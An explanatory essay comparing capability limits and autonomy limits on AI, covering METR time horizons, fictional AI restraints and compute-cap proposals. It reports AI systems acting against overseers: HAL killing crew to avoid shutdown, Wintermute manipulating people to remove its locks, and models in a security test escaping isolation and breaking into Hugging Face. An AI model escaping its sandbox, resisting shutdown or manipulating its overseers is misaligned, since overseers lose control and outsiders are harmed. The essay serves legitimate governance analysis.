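# Limiting what AI systems can do and limiting what they may do alone: the proposals and the arguments for each

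## What capability and autonomy mean, and how to tell which one a proposal limits

Most proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) limit either capability or autonomy. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task. A cap on the computing power used to train a new model limits capability, and so does a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them. A rule that a person must approve every purchase an AI system makes limits its autonomy but leaves its capability unchanged.

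The two kinds of limit protect against different things. Requiring a person to approve an AI's purchases would do little to stop a chatbot from teaching a terrorist to build a weapon. A ban on superintelligence would do little to keep software from gradually taking over a bank's lending decisions, since much weaker software can already refuse a loan. But it is often hard to tell whether a proposal limits capability or autonomy, and the best-known measure of AI progress mixes the two.

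### How an AI system is made and run

People write the instructions in an ordinary computer program, but modern AI systems learn their tasks from data or experience. Almost all of the important ones are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes training as a long series of small changes to these weights, each meant to improve a numerical score. For example, a network learning to recognise images outputs a probability for each possible label. The training algorithm calculates how changing the weights would affect the score, adjusts them in the direction that improves it most, and repeats this a huge number of times.

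Training produces a model. Running the model is called inference, and anyone with a copy of its weights can do it. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Training and inference both use compute, or computing work, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Aguirre puts the compute used to train the leading models of early 2025 at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, matching that would take around a billion years.

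More training compute reliably improves a model's results on clearly defined measures, which is why many proposals use compute as a stand-in for capability. Developers can make a model more capable after training too. They can let it use more compute on each question, so that it works through a problem in many passes. They can also add scaffolding, software that passes the model's output on to the next step. For example, one copy of the model might propose several solutions to a maths problem, a second check them and a third write up the answer. Scaffolding can also connect the model to tools such as a browser or a code terminal. This makes it an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal.

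### Capability without autonomy, and the reverse

AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's highest-ranked players, by four games to one in March 2016. The program was highly capable in a very narrow field but had almost no autonomy. It chose a move when its turn came, a person placed the stone on the board, and it could do nothing else.

A self-driving car is narrow too, but it acts on its own, and its actions take effect before anyone can review them. In *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler recounts how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle (she was pushing one). About a second before impact, it determined that the car had to brake hard, but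 automatic emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. A safety driver was on board but did not prevent the collision. The car had more autonomy than its capability justified, and no cap on the power of AI systems would have applied to it.

A chatbot that only answers questions has the opposite profile. It can discuss law, medicine and programming, often at a high level, but the user decides what to do with the answer. With a browser, a payment card and a code terminal, the same model becomes an agent that books flights, buys goods, and writes and runs software. The weights may be identical, so a rule about weights treats the chatbot and the agent alike, while a rule about unapproved actions applies only to the agent.

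Autonomy is usually the point of the product, which Wheeler presents as a dilemma for self-driving cars. If a car needs human input before it categorises or acts, it isn't driving itself, and its owner loses the benefit. Letting it act alone brings safety risks and makes it unclear whom to blame when it goes wrong. Any limit on autonomy takes away some of the product's benefit.

Wheeler also separates two meanings of "autonomous". In the milder sense, people cede control to a system within some domain, as they do to the car. In the stronger sense, the system forms its own goals and revises them from experience, as the rebellious machines of fiction do. Both kinds of autonomy come in degrees. Rules can regulate the milder kind because an inspector can check whether a person approved an action. The stronger kind is much harder to regulate because, as Aguirre points out, it is enormously difficult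 to know a system's inner goals from the outside.

### Aguirre's three properties

The word "capability" covers both how well a system performs and how widely, and Aguirre pulls these apart. His three properties are autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He draws them as three overlapping circles. The initials spell AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence, and Aguirre uses the term for systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the best humans. The four systems above would sit in the diagram roughly like this:

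| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Low | Low | Above the best humans |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate to high |
| Chatbot that only answers | Low | High | High |
| Agent that books, buys and writes code | High, if its user lets it run | High | High |

Aguirre's central claim is that danger is greatest where the three circles overlap, because a system that lacks any one of the properties is easier to predict or control. A narrow system has a predictable scope. A chess program may make moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. With a passive system, a person still stands between the output and the world. If a system isn't very intelligent, people can usually spot its mistakes and counter its plans. A highly general, autonomous and intelligent system has none of these safeguards, and it could replace people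 outright instead of only helping them. Aguirre would rather see developers build Tool AI, which serves human decisions and does not pursue goals independently. Tool AI may be extremely capable as long as it stays out of the overlap, and he proposes compute caps and strict legal liability to keep developers from building systems that fall within it.

The diagram is a persuasive account of how people might lose control of AI, but a weaker account of danger in general. A person with bad intentions can supply the autonomy that a chatbot lacks by carrying out its instructions, and an autonomous weapon needs very little generality to kill the wrong people. Aguirre accepts that powerful tools will be disruptive, but argues that societies can govern those risks as they govern the risks of other powerful technologies. Anyone who doubts that societies can do this for, say, expert help with making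 a pathogen will want a capability limit even on systems that never act alone.

### Whether autonomy is a design decision

Limiting autonomy without limiting capability only makes sense if one can change without the other in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that this is possible, treating an agent's autonomy as "a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability". It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. An agent with excellent benchmark scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker agent can run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. The essay illustrates this with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and environment stay fixed while only the user's role changes, through five levels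 from operator to observer.

The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but does sums all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Someone drafting a rule can therefore restrict what the agent can reach separately from when it has to ask.

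The definition would create a loophole if it were copied into a law, though, because the "user" in the essay may be another AI system. An agent that got a second agent's approval for every step could count as having low autonomy, even though no person had decided anything. A rule meant to protect human decisions has to require human approval.

The essay supports its claim with definitions and worked examples, and the claim seems right as a description of what developers can choose. Aguirre's account of what happened in practice suggests otherwise. He wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose systems had mostly stayed tool-like, partly by design but largely because they were not competent enough to be entrusted with complex actions. His list of what they still needed for autonomy consists mostly of abilities, starting with planning.

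Planning is a capability. A system either can or can't break a goal into steps, notice that one has failed and find another route, and if it can't, permission to act alone is of little use. The same is true if the system is unreliable. In Aguirre's example, a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and each step must be about 97 percent reliable for the task to succeed half the time. By the same arithmetic, raising reliability from 97 to 99 percent per step lengthens the job a system has even odds of finishing from about 23 steps to about 69, which triples the length of job that a person can sensibly hand over.

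Capability thus sets a ceiling on useful autonomy, and developers choose how far below it an agent runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* concedes that capability may influence autonomy. When agents fail often, an approval step saves money. Once they rarely fail, the same step seems like a delay, and a competitor may drop it. Commercial pressure to loosen an autonomy limit therefore grows as models improve, although developers remain technically able to keep it.

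### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the measure of progress closest to the border between capability and autonomy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the 50% task-completion time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

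METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

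where t is the time a human needs, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon works out as h × 4^(−1/b), so if b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, and METR (2026) cautions that they are not fully independent estimates.

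METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended. The exponential trend continues on tasks a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress is less even where success depends on judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's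 Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. METR says that a horizon of 16 hours, for example, doesn't mean a model can run unattended for 16 hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't depend on what anyone permits a model to do. But agents get no human help during the test, so the horizon rises both when a model gets better at the individual steps and when it gets better at continuing without help. It is a capability measure that mostly shows how much autonomy has become practical.

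The time horizon doesn't measure how much autonomy people actually grant. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compared an earlier METR horizon of nearly five hours with records from its coding agent, Claude Code. About 99.9% of the agent's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, and the typical turn was much shorter. Anthropic warned against comparing these figures directly, because the horizon is in human working time and the turns are in machine running time. It added that in real use Claude pauses to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. An autonomy limit regulates those pauses and interruptions, which the time horizon leaves out.

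The exact length of a time horizon is also uncertain, which matters to anyone who wants to write one into law. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

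The same proportional increase in time horizon can be a small or a large gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Doubling a model's horizon also doesn't double the amount of work it automates. METR expects a model with twice the horizon to need fewer human interventions, but to fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

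### Three questions to ask of a proposal

A proposal's wording is a poor guide to whether it limits capability or autonomy, and three questions work better. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* quotes it, refers to both in one phrase when it assigns "significantly higher risk" to systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities".

1. Which property triggers the rule? Look for the fact that an inspector would have to establish. If it is the amount of training compute, a test score or the presence of some ability, the trigger is capability. If it is whether a person approved an action, the trigger is autonomy. Some rules are mixed: they might require human approval only for models above a certain score.
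2. At what stage does the rule bite? A rule on training stops the weights from existing. A rule on internal use governs what a developer does with a model before anyone outside sees it. Release rules decide who gets access, which matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Rules on operation apply each time the system acts.
3. Which danger does the rule answer? The main candidates are misuse by people, loss of control over a system, runaway improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same) and the displacement of human decisions, where people go on formally in charge while software makes the choices.

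Suppose a government forbids companies to release any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. This is a capability limit because an inspector would check a test score, although the wording suggests a limit on how long a system may run alone. The rule would mainly guard against misuse by outsiders. It applies only at release, so the developer may still train the model and use it internally, even to design its successor. The rule would therefore do little about runaway improvement and nothing about loss of control inside the company. The threshold would also be imprecise, since a measured 40 hours could mean anything from about 17 to 92 hours if the human times were off by as much as in ErnestScribbler's worst case.

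Suppose that no AI agent may spend money, send messages outside its organisation or alter running software until a named person has approved that particular action. This rule limits autonomy, and it applies equally to all agents, however capable they are. It applies when an agent is in use, so a regulator could enforce it against a bank that keeps logs, but could hardly enforce it against someone running an open-weight model at home. It protects human decisions directly, provided that the approvers have the time and knowledge to say no, and it gives some protection against loss of control. It doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a fraudster would approve the fraud. It also doesn't restrict research, so an agent inside an AI company could spend weeks designing a better model without anyone's approval.

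## Kill switches and shackles in fiction

Fiction writers imagined restraints on artificial minds long before any legislature tried to impose them. Their stories gave the public debate much of its vocabulary, along with a picture of AI limits in which a powerful mind strains against a restraint that eventually fails. That picture fits some real proposals fairly well and others hardly at all. The eight works below, dating from 1942 to 2019, cover capability limits, autonomy limits, limits on self-improvement, and shutdown.

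### Rules of conduct and an outright ban

Isaac Asimov first set out all of his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot must not injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless doing so would break the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

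In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury need selenium to keep their life support going, and one of them sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. The order is casual, so Speedy's urge to obey it is weak. Its urge to protect itself is unusually strong, because Speedy was expensive and the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law. Something near the pool endangers the robot, and at a certain distance the two urges balance exactly. Although all the laws are working as designed, Speedy runs in circles there until one of the engineers walks out into the deadly heat and the First Law overrides everything else.

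The First Law's clause against allowing harm through inaction also causes trouble. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rushing to rescue staff from radiation that is safe for humans but ruins robots, so the company builds some robots without the clause. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to. With the clause, a robot has to intervene even when nobody has asked it to, which gives it more autonomy. Asimov took this furthest in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). The Machines that manage the world economy quietly push their human opponents aside because they calculate that humanity would be worse off without the Machines. They still follow the First Law as they understand it, but people no longer run the economy.

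In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), humanity banned thinking machines outright after an ancient revolt, the Butlerian Jihad, and a religious commandment upholds the ban. Specially trained people do the work of computers. One character explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but this let other people with machines enslave them. The ban is therefore a response to the danger posed by the machines' owners. A 2002 prequel by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson retells the Jihad as a war against the machines themselves.

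The ban in *Dune* largely holds for thousands of years, although in the later novels the engineers of the planet Ix sell devices that skirt it. The ban doesn't make the society free, since power passes to whoever controls the trained people and the drug that makes space travel possible.

### Off switches

Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has one of the best-known shutdowns in fiction. The computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. After HAL reports a fault that seems not to exist, the astronauts Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole and three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock, climbs into the computer's core and removes its modules one at a time until HAL can only sing "Daisy Bell".

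In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Bowman manages to shut HAL down, but only after four people have died. He can do so because HAL controls neither the emergency airlock nor access to its own modules. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains why HAL turned on the crew. HAL had a general duty to report information accurately but specific orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, and it would no longer have to lie to them if the crew were dead.

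*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is about a supercomputer deliberately built without an off switch. The United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat. These defenses are meant to keep saboteurs out, but they also keep out the builders. When Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and starts giving orders, its makers try to overload it with a doctored test program and secretly disarm the missiles. Colossus has the programmers executed, then detonates two missiles as a warning to everyone else. The decision to omit an off switch had some logic, since anyone who steals or captures one can use it.

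In Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), the shutdown is automatic. The Tyrell Corporation makes replicants, artificial humans who work in off-world colonies. Its designers expect the latest model to develop emotions of its own after a few years, so they give it a four-year lifespan. Nobody has to monitor the limit or decide when to use it. Roy Batty, who leads a group of escaped replicants, reaches Tyrell and demands more life, but learns that the limit is irreversible. The limit ends Batty's life on schedule, but it also motivates the violence, including his killing of Tyrell.

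### The locks in *Neuromancer*

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) places several limits on its AIs at once. The two main AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, belong to the wealthy Tessier-Ashpool family. *Wintermute and Neuromancer, Godlike AIs* (Reiss-Davis, 2005), a student essay from Brown University, describes them as built for limited functions under the strict control of the Turing Registry, which polices AI in the novel. Angry Bear's blog review, *Neuromancer* (2025), quotes the hacker Case, who says the smartest AIs are "as smart as the Turing heat is willing to let 'em get". Hardware inside each machine stops it from increasing its own intelligence, and a device can destroy it if it tries.

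These locks don't stop the people who can open them. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it rebuilds the personality of a broken soldier and uses him to hire Case and Molly, a mercenary. Case works under the threat of a slow poison in his blood. When Turing officers arrest him, Wintermute kills them. The team then breaks into the family's villa and gets the password from one of the heirs, and the two AIs merge into a superintelligence. The family had planned this merger, which the regulator was trying to prevent, and had programmed Wintermute to want it.

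One speech in the novel mixes up autonomy and capability, which a careful rule has to keep separate. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, tells Case, "Autonomy, that's the bugaboo, where your AI's are concerned." It then guesses that the job is to cut the shackles that keep the machine from getting smarter, which limit its self-improvement. The Flatline also doubts that anyone could tell a move by the parent company from one the AI made alone, a distinction that a limit on autonomy depends on.

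### Shackled minds

The video game *Mass Effect 2* (2010) uses the word "shackled" for EDI, the AI aboard the spaceship *Normandy*. EDI's programming inhibits its decisions and denies it full control of the ship. When hostile aliens board the ship and capture most of the crew, EDI talks the pilot, Joker, through removing the blocks. It then takes over the ship's defences and drives off the attackers. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, observes that the safeguards were unnecessary because EDI is just as loyal without them. EDI keeps its new powers but, according to the games encyclopedia Gamicus, is usually content to advise the crew.

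*Lancer* (2019), a tabletop role-playing game about pilots of giant fighting machines, has ordinary computer companions, which simulate intelligence without being conscious, and "non-human persons", which people keep shackled. According to TV Tropes, people shackle them for fear of havoc like that caused by RA, an earlier being of uncertain intentions. Players can release a non-human person deliberately, and it can also get loose by accident. TV Tropes stresses that these beings aren't artificial intelligences, since people contain them in technology but did not design them.

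| Work | Kind of limit | Means | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's robot stories | Autonomy | Ranked rules in the robot's brain | The rules mostly hold, with results nobody wanted |
| *Dune* | Capability | A religious and legal ban | Largely holds; human elites gain power |
| *2001* | Shutdown | Removing modules by hand | Works after four deaths |
| *Colossus* | Shutdown | None, by design | The makers never regain control |
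| *Blade Runner* | Shutdown | A four-year lifespan | Holds, and drives a replicant to kill |
| *Neuromancer* | Self-improvement and capability, backed by shutdown | Hardware locks, police and a destructive device | Fails once people help the AI |
| *Mass Effect 2* | Autonomy | Blocks on decisions and access | The pilot removes them, and the AI stays loyal |
| *Lancer* | Autonomy | Shackles on a non-human mind | Hold until someone or something breaks them |

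Asimov's laws are hard to classify as limits on autonomy. An ordinary autonomy limit lets a system do almost anything once a person approves it, but the First Law forbids a robot to hurt someone even on a direct order.

### A mind held back and a mind never built

Shackles in fiction restrain a mind that is already complete. Wintermute is fully formed before the novel begins, and EDI needs no new training to run the *Normandy*. Release is therefore quick and looks like liberation. If a complete mind is being held back, it may want to get out, and the restraint is morally suspect because holding a person in chains is wrong.

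A model's abilities come from its training, so a cap on training, unlike a shackle, leaves no hidden abilities to unlock and no capable system that could resent being restrained. Anyone who wants to defeat the cap has to find the chips, money and time to train a new system. Of the eight works, only *Dune* is mainly about this kind of limit, and its drama comes from the people who take the machines' place.

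Shackling better describes many autonomy limits. An agent that must ask before it spends money can have exactly the same weights as one that needn't ask, so changing its settings is enough to release it. Some safeguards against misuse are similar. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse requests for dangerous instructions while the relevant knowledge stays in its weights, and a cleverly worded request may still draw it out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to train the refusals away. One way to compare proposals is to ask what a person would have to do to undo each limit. Changing a setting takes minutes, whereas training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute.

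Even there, the comparison is misleading if it suggests that the system must be trying to escape. A rule that a person must approve each payment makes just as much sense for a bookkeeping program with no wishes. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe was not trying to escape human control. Approval rules can also fail in ways too undramatic for fiction, such as a tired employee clicking "yes" two hundred times a day.

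In Asimov's later robot stories, the Three Laws are part of the mathematics of the robot's brain. Engineers can't build a working brain without them, so nobody can free a robot by removing them. An expert in *The Caves of Steel* estimates that redoing the theory from scratch would take a century. Developers who train good conduct into a model hope for something similar, but today's training doesn't mathematically guarantee it. Asimov had doubts even about his own version. In "Robot Dreams", a robot dreams of a world where the first two laws have vanished and only self-protection remains, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin immediately destroys it.

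### Whether stories count as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known case against arguing from such stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He writes that when he brings up advanced AI, people often ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots, and he argues that these stories can mislead people who don't believe them.

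The objection is partly that storytellers have to entertain, which is a different job from forecasting. A forecaster can also assign probabilities to many possible outcomes, while a novelist must choose one and fill it with detail. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. Finally, people start from a famous story, ask how far the future will resemble it, and adjust from there, so they never consider possibilities that the story left out.

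The problem is especially bad for stories about restraints, because most plots need the restraint to fail. A film in which the crew switches HAL off at the first sign of trouble would last about twenty minutes. Bayes' rule shows why adding up such failures proves nothing. For two rival hypotheses, that restraints usually fail and that they usually work,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | usually fail) / P(evidence | usually work)

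Suppose that nine in ten stories about AI would feature a broken restraint whichever hypothesis were true, because audiences like them. The fraction is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds don't change. Comforting stories don't change the odds either. EDI stays loyal after release because the game's writers decided it would, so its loyalty is no evidence that unshackling a real system is safe.

I think this objection is correct about probabilities, but it leaves a different use of fiction untouched.

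Lawyers and philosophers often argue from invented cases because a case can test a rule without ever having happened. It only has to be consistent and show harm following even though everybody obeys the rule.

Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" shows that deleting half a sentence from a safety rule can permit a killing, and his "The Evitable Conflict" shows that a duty to prevent harm can justify taking control away from people. Asimov later added a law that puts humanity above any individual, but in *Foundation and Earth* the robot Daneel admits that it is unworkable in practice, because a person is concrete and an injury to one can be judged, while humanity is an abstraction. Anyone who drafts a rule requiring AI to serve "the interests of humanity" faces the same difficulty. *Neuromancer* shows a different weakness, in controls that bind the machine but can't stop people from working for it.

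A case like this applies to real AI systems only if it doesn't depend on invented machinery. Speedy circles the pool because two urges in his fictional brain balance at a certain distance, and a modern neural network has no separate setting for the strength of each law. But the manufacturer also strengthened one rule without checking how it would interact with a carelessly worded order, and that mistake does carry over. The story shows only that this gap in checking exists. Tests and incident records are needed to find out how often it would matter and what it would take to close it.

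### Fiction in lawmaking and the press

Lawmakers have used these stories in both ways. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. Its opening recital refers to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the playwright Karel Čapek, which mainly sets a mood. Parliament makes better use of Asimov later in the resolution, where it treats the Three Laws as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, reasoning that nobody can convert the laws into machine code. This moves the duty from the machine to someone a court can hold responsible. In an annex, Parliament asks designers to build in kill switches.

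Journalists writing about AI kill switches tend to cite *The Terminator*. In the films, the military computer network Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war in response. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, Yona's article for the legal website FindLaw, covers the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models. It opens with the films and closes with a nervous joke about Skynet being fictional.

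The event that prompted the bill happened during a security test of OpenAI's models. According to Yona, the test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and tools, to take what they needed for the assignment. Skynet attacks people to save itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them. A reader watching for hatred or a survival instinct could easily miss the danger in that.

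The Skynet comparison also makes shutdown seem the obvious remedy, since the films' plot depends on a failed attempt to shut Skynet down. An approval step before the models could reach an outside system, or better isolation of the test, would have taken effect earlier. Yona does question whether anyone could shut down a system that had already escaped its constraints, a practical doubt that the joke might otherwise hide.

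## Capping the computing power that goes into AI

A compute cap forbids anyone to build or run an AI system that takes more than a set amount of computation. It limits capability indirectly, by counting operations rather than measuring what the system can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and ideally it would limit abilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers find out what a model can do only after training it, when containing it may already be impossible, whereas they can estimate its compute before training starts.

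Compute is also easier to police than software. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, compares compute to enriched uranium because it is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, but AI chips are physical goods that few companies know how to make. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A regulator could therefore start from the sales records of a few companies.

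### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses this formula and gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Dividing by 6 × 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

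These proposals usually measure hardware in Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second is a more realistic figure. At that speed, 100,000 chips together do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in the proposals below.

Running a model takes only the first two of the six operations per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each token it generates.

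### Thresholds that trigger duties

The compute thresholds already in law place extra requirements on developers who exceed them, but do not cap the compute a developer may use. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million.

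Rahman cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5. Both are above the EU figure, so the EU places extra duties on OpenAI. A worldwide cap at the same figure would have barred OpenAI from training either model.

A measure can be good enough for a threshold but too crude for a cap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from having the model. The EU can also correct its threshold fairly quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission may change it by delegated act, without approval from the full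 Parliament. Rival governments would probably find it harder to revise a worldwide cap they had negotiated.

### Aguirre's cap and the chips that would enforce it

Aguirre proposes a reporting threshold and two caps. Developers would have to report the compute of any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. No AI output could take more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total to produce, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. These figures are starting points that governments could adjust.

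Aguirre's total would include every computation that could have changed the output. Besides the final training run, this covers preparing data, later fine-tuning and producing the answer. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, that model's compute would count too. Compute used for discarded trial versions would not count.

The rate cap is meant to stop AI systems from operating too quickly for people to keep up, but it is a loose limit. A model that uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token could still produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies to work together on one project at 50 tokens a second each. Whether that is safe depends on how capable each copy is, so the rate cap relies heavily on the training cap.

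Aguirre wants much of the enforcement built into AI chips. Their security features would be similar to those in many phones, which already accept only approved operating systems and become useless to a thief. A regulator, or "governor", would license a chip to do a certain amount of work. When the chip had used up its allowance, it would stop until the governor sent a new permission. If the allowances were small, the governor could turn a model off by not renewing them. Chips could also report their location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

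The remote permissions would apply to fast-linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s at their rated speed. Under Aguirre's plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, it would require them to register large runs and would impose the new rules on chipmakers. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries would follow. Finally, an international agency would receive readings directly from the hardware and could lower the cap, or raise it if developers proved that larger systems were safe.

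### MIRI's draft agreement and *A Narrow Path*

MIRI's own proposal is far stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Existing models could stay in use, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to hand over all the training code and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the data.

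MIRI deliberately set the ban below the level of the leading models, although it doesn't believe those models are dangerous in the relevant sense, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it makes sense to brake now.

The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be moved to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Countries would update their registers of these chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. If a country or company broke the rules, the others could respond with diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project by other means.

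*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It would first require national licences for models over a certain size, measured largely by training compute. Regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. International institutions would then keep rivalry between countries from undoing these controls.

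The table sets Aguirre's figures beside those in MIRI's draft.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training from | Limit on computing speed | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second for one AI system | Chips that need renewed permission |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | About 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second (16 H100s) outside monitored sites | Inspectors and a register of chips |

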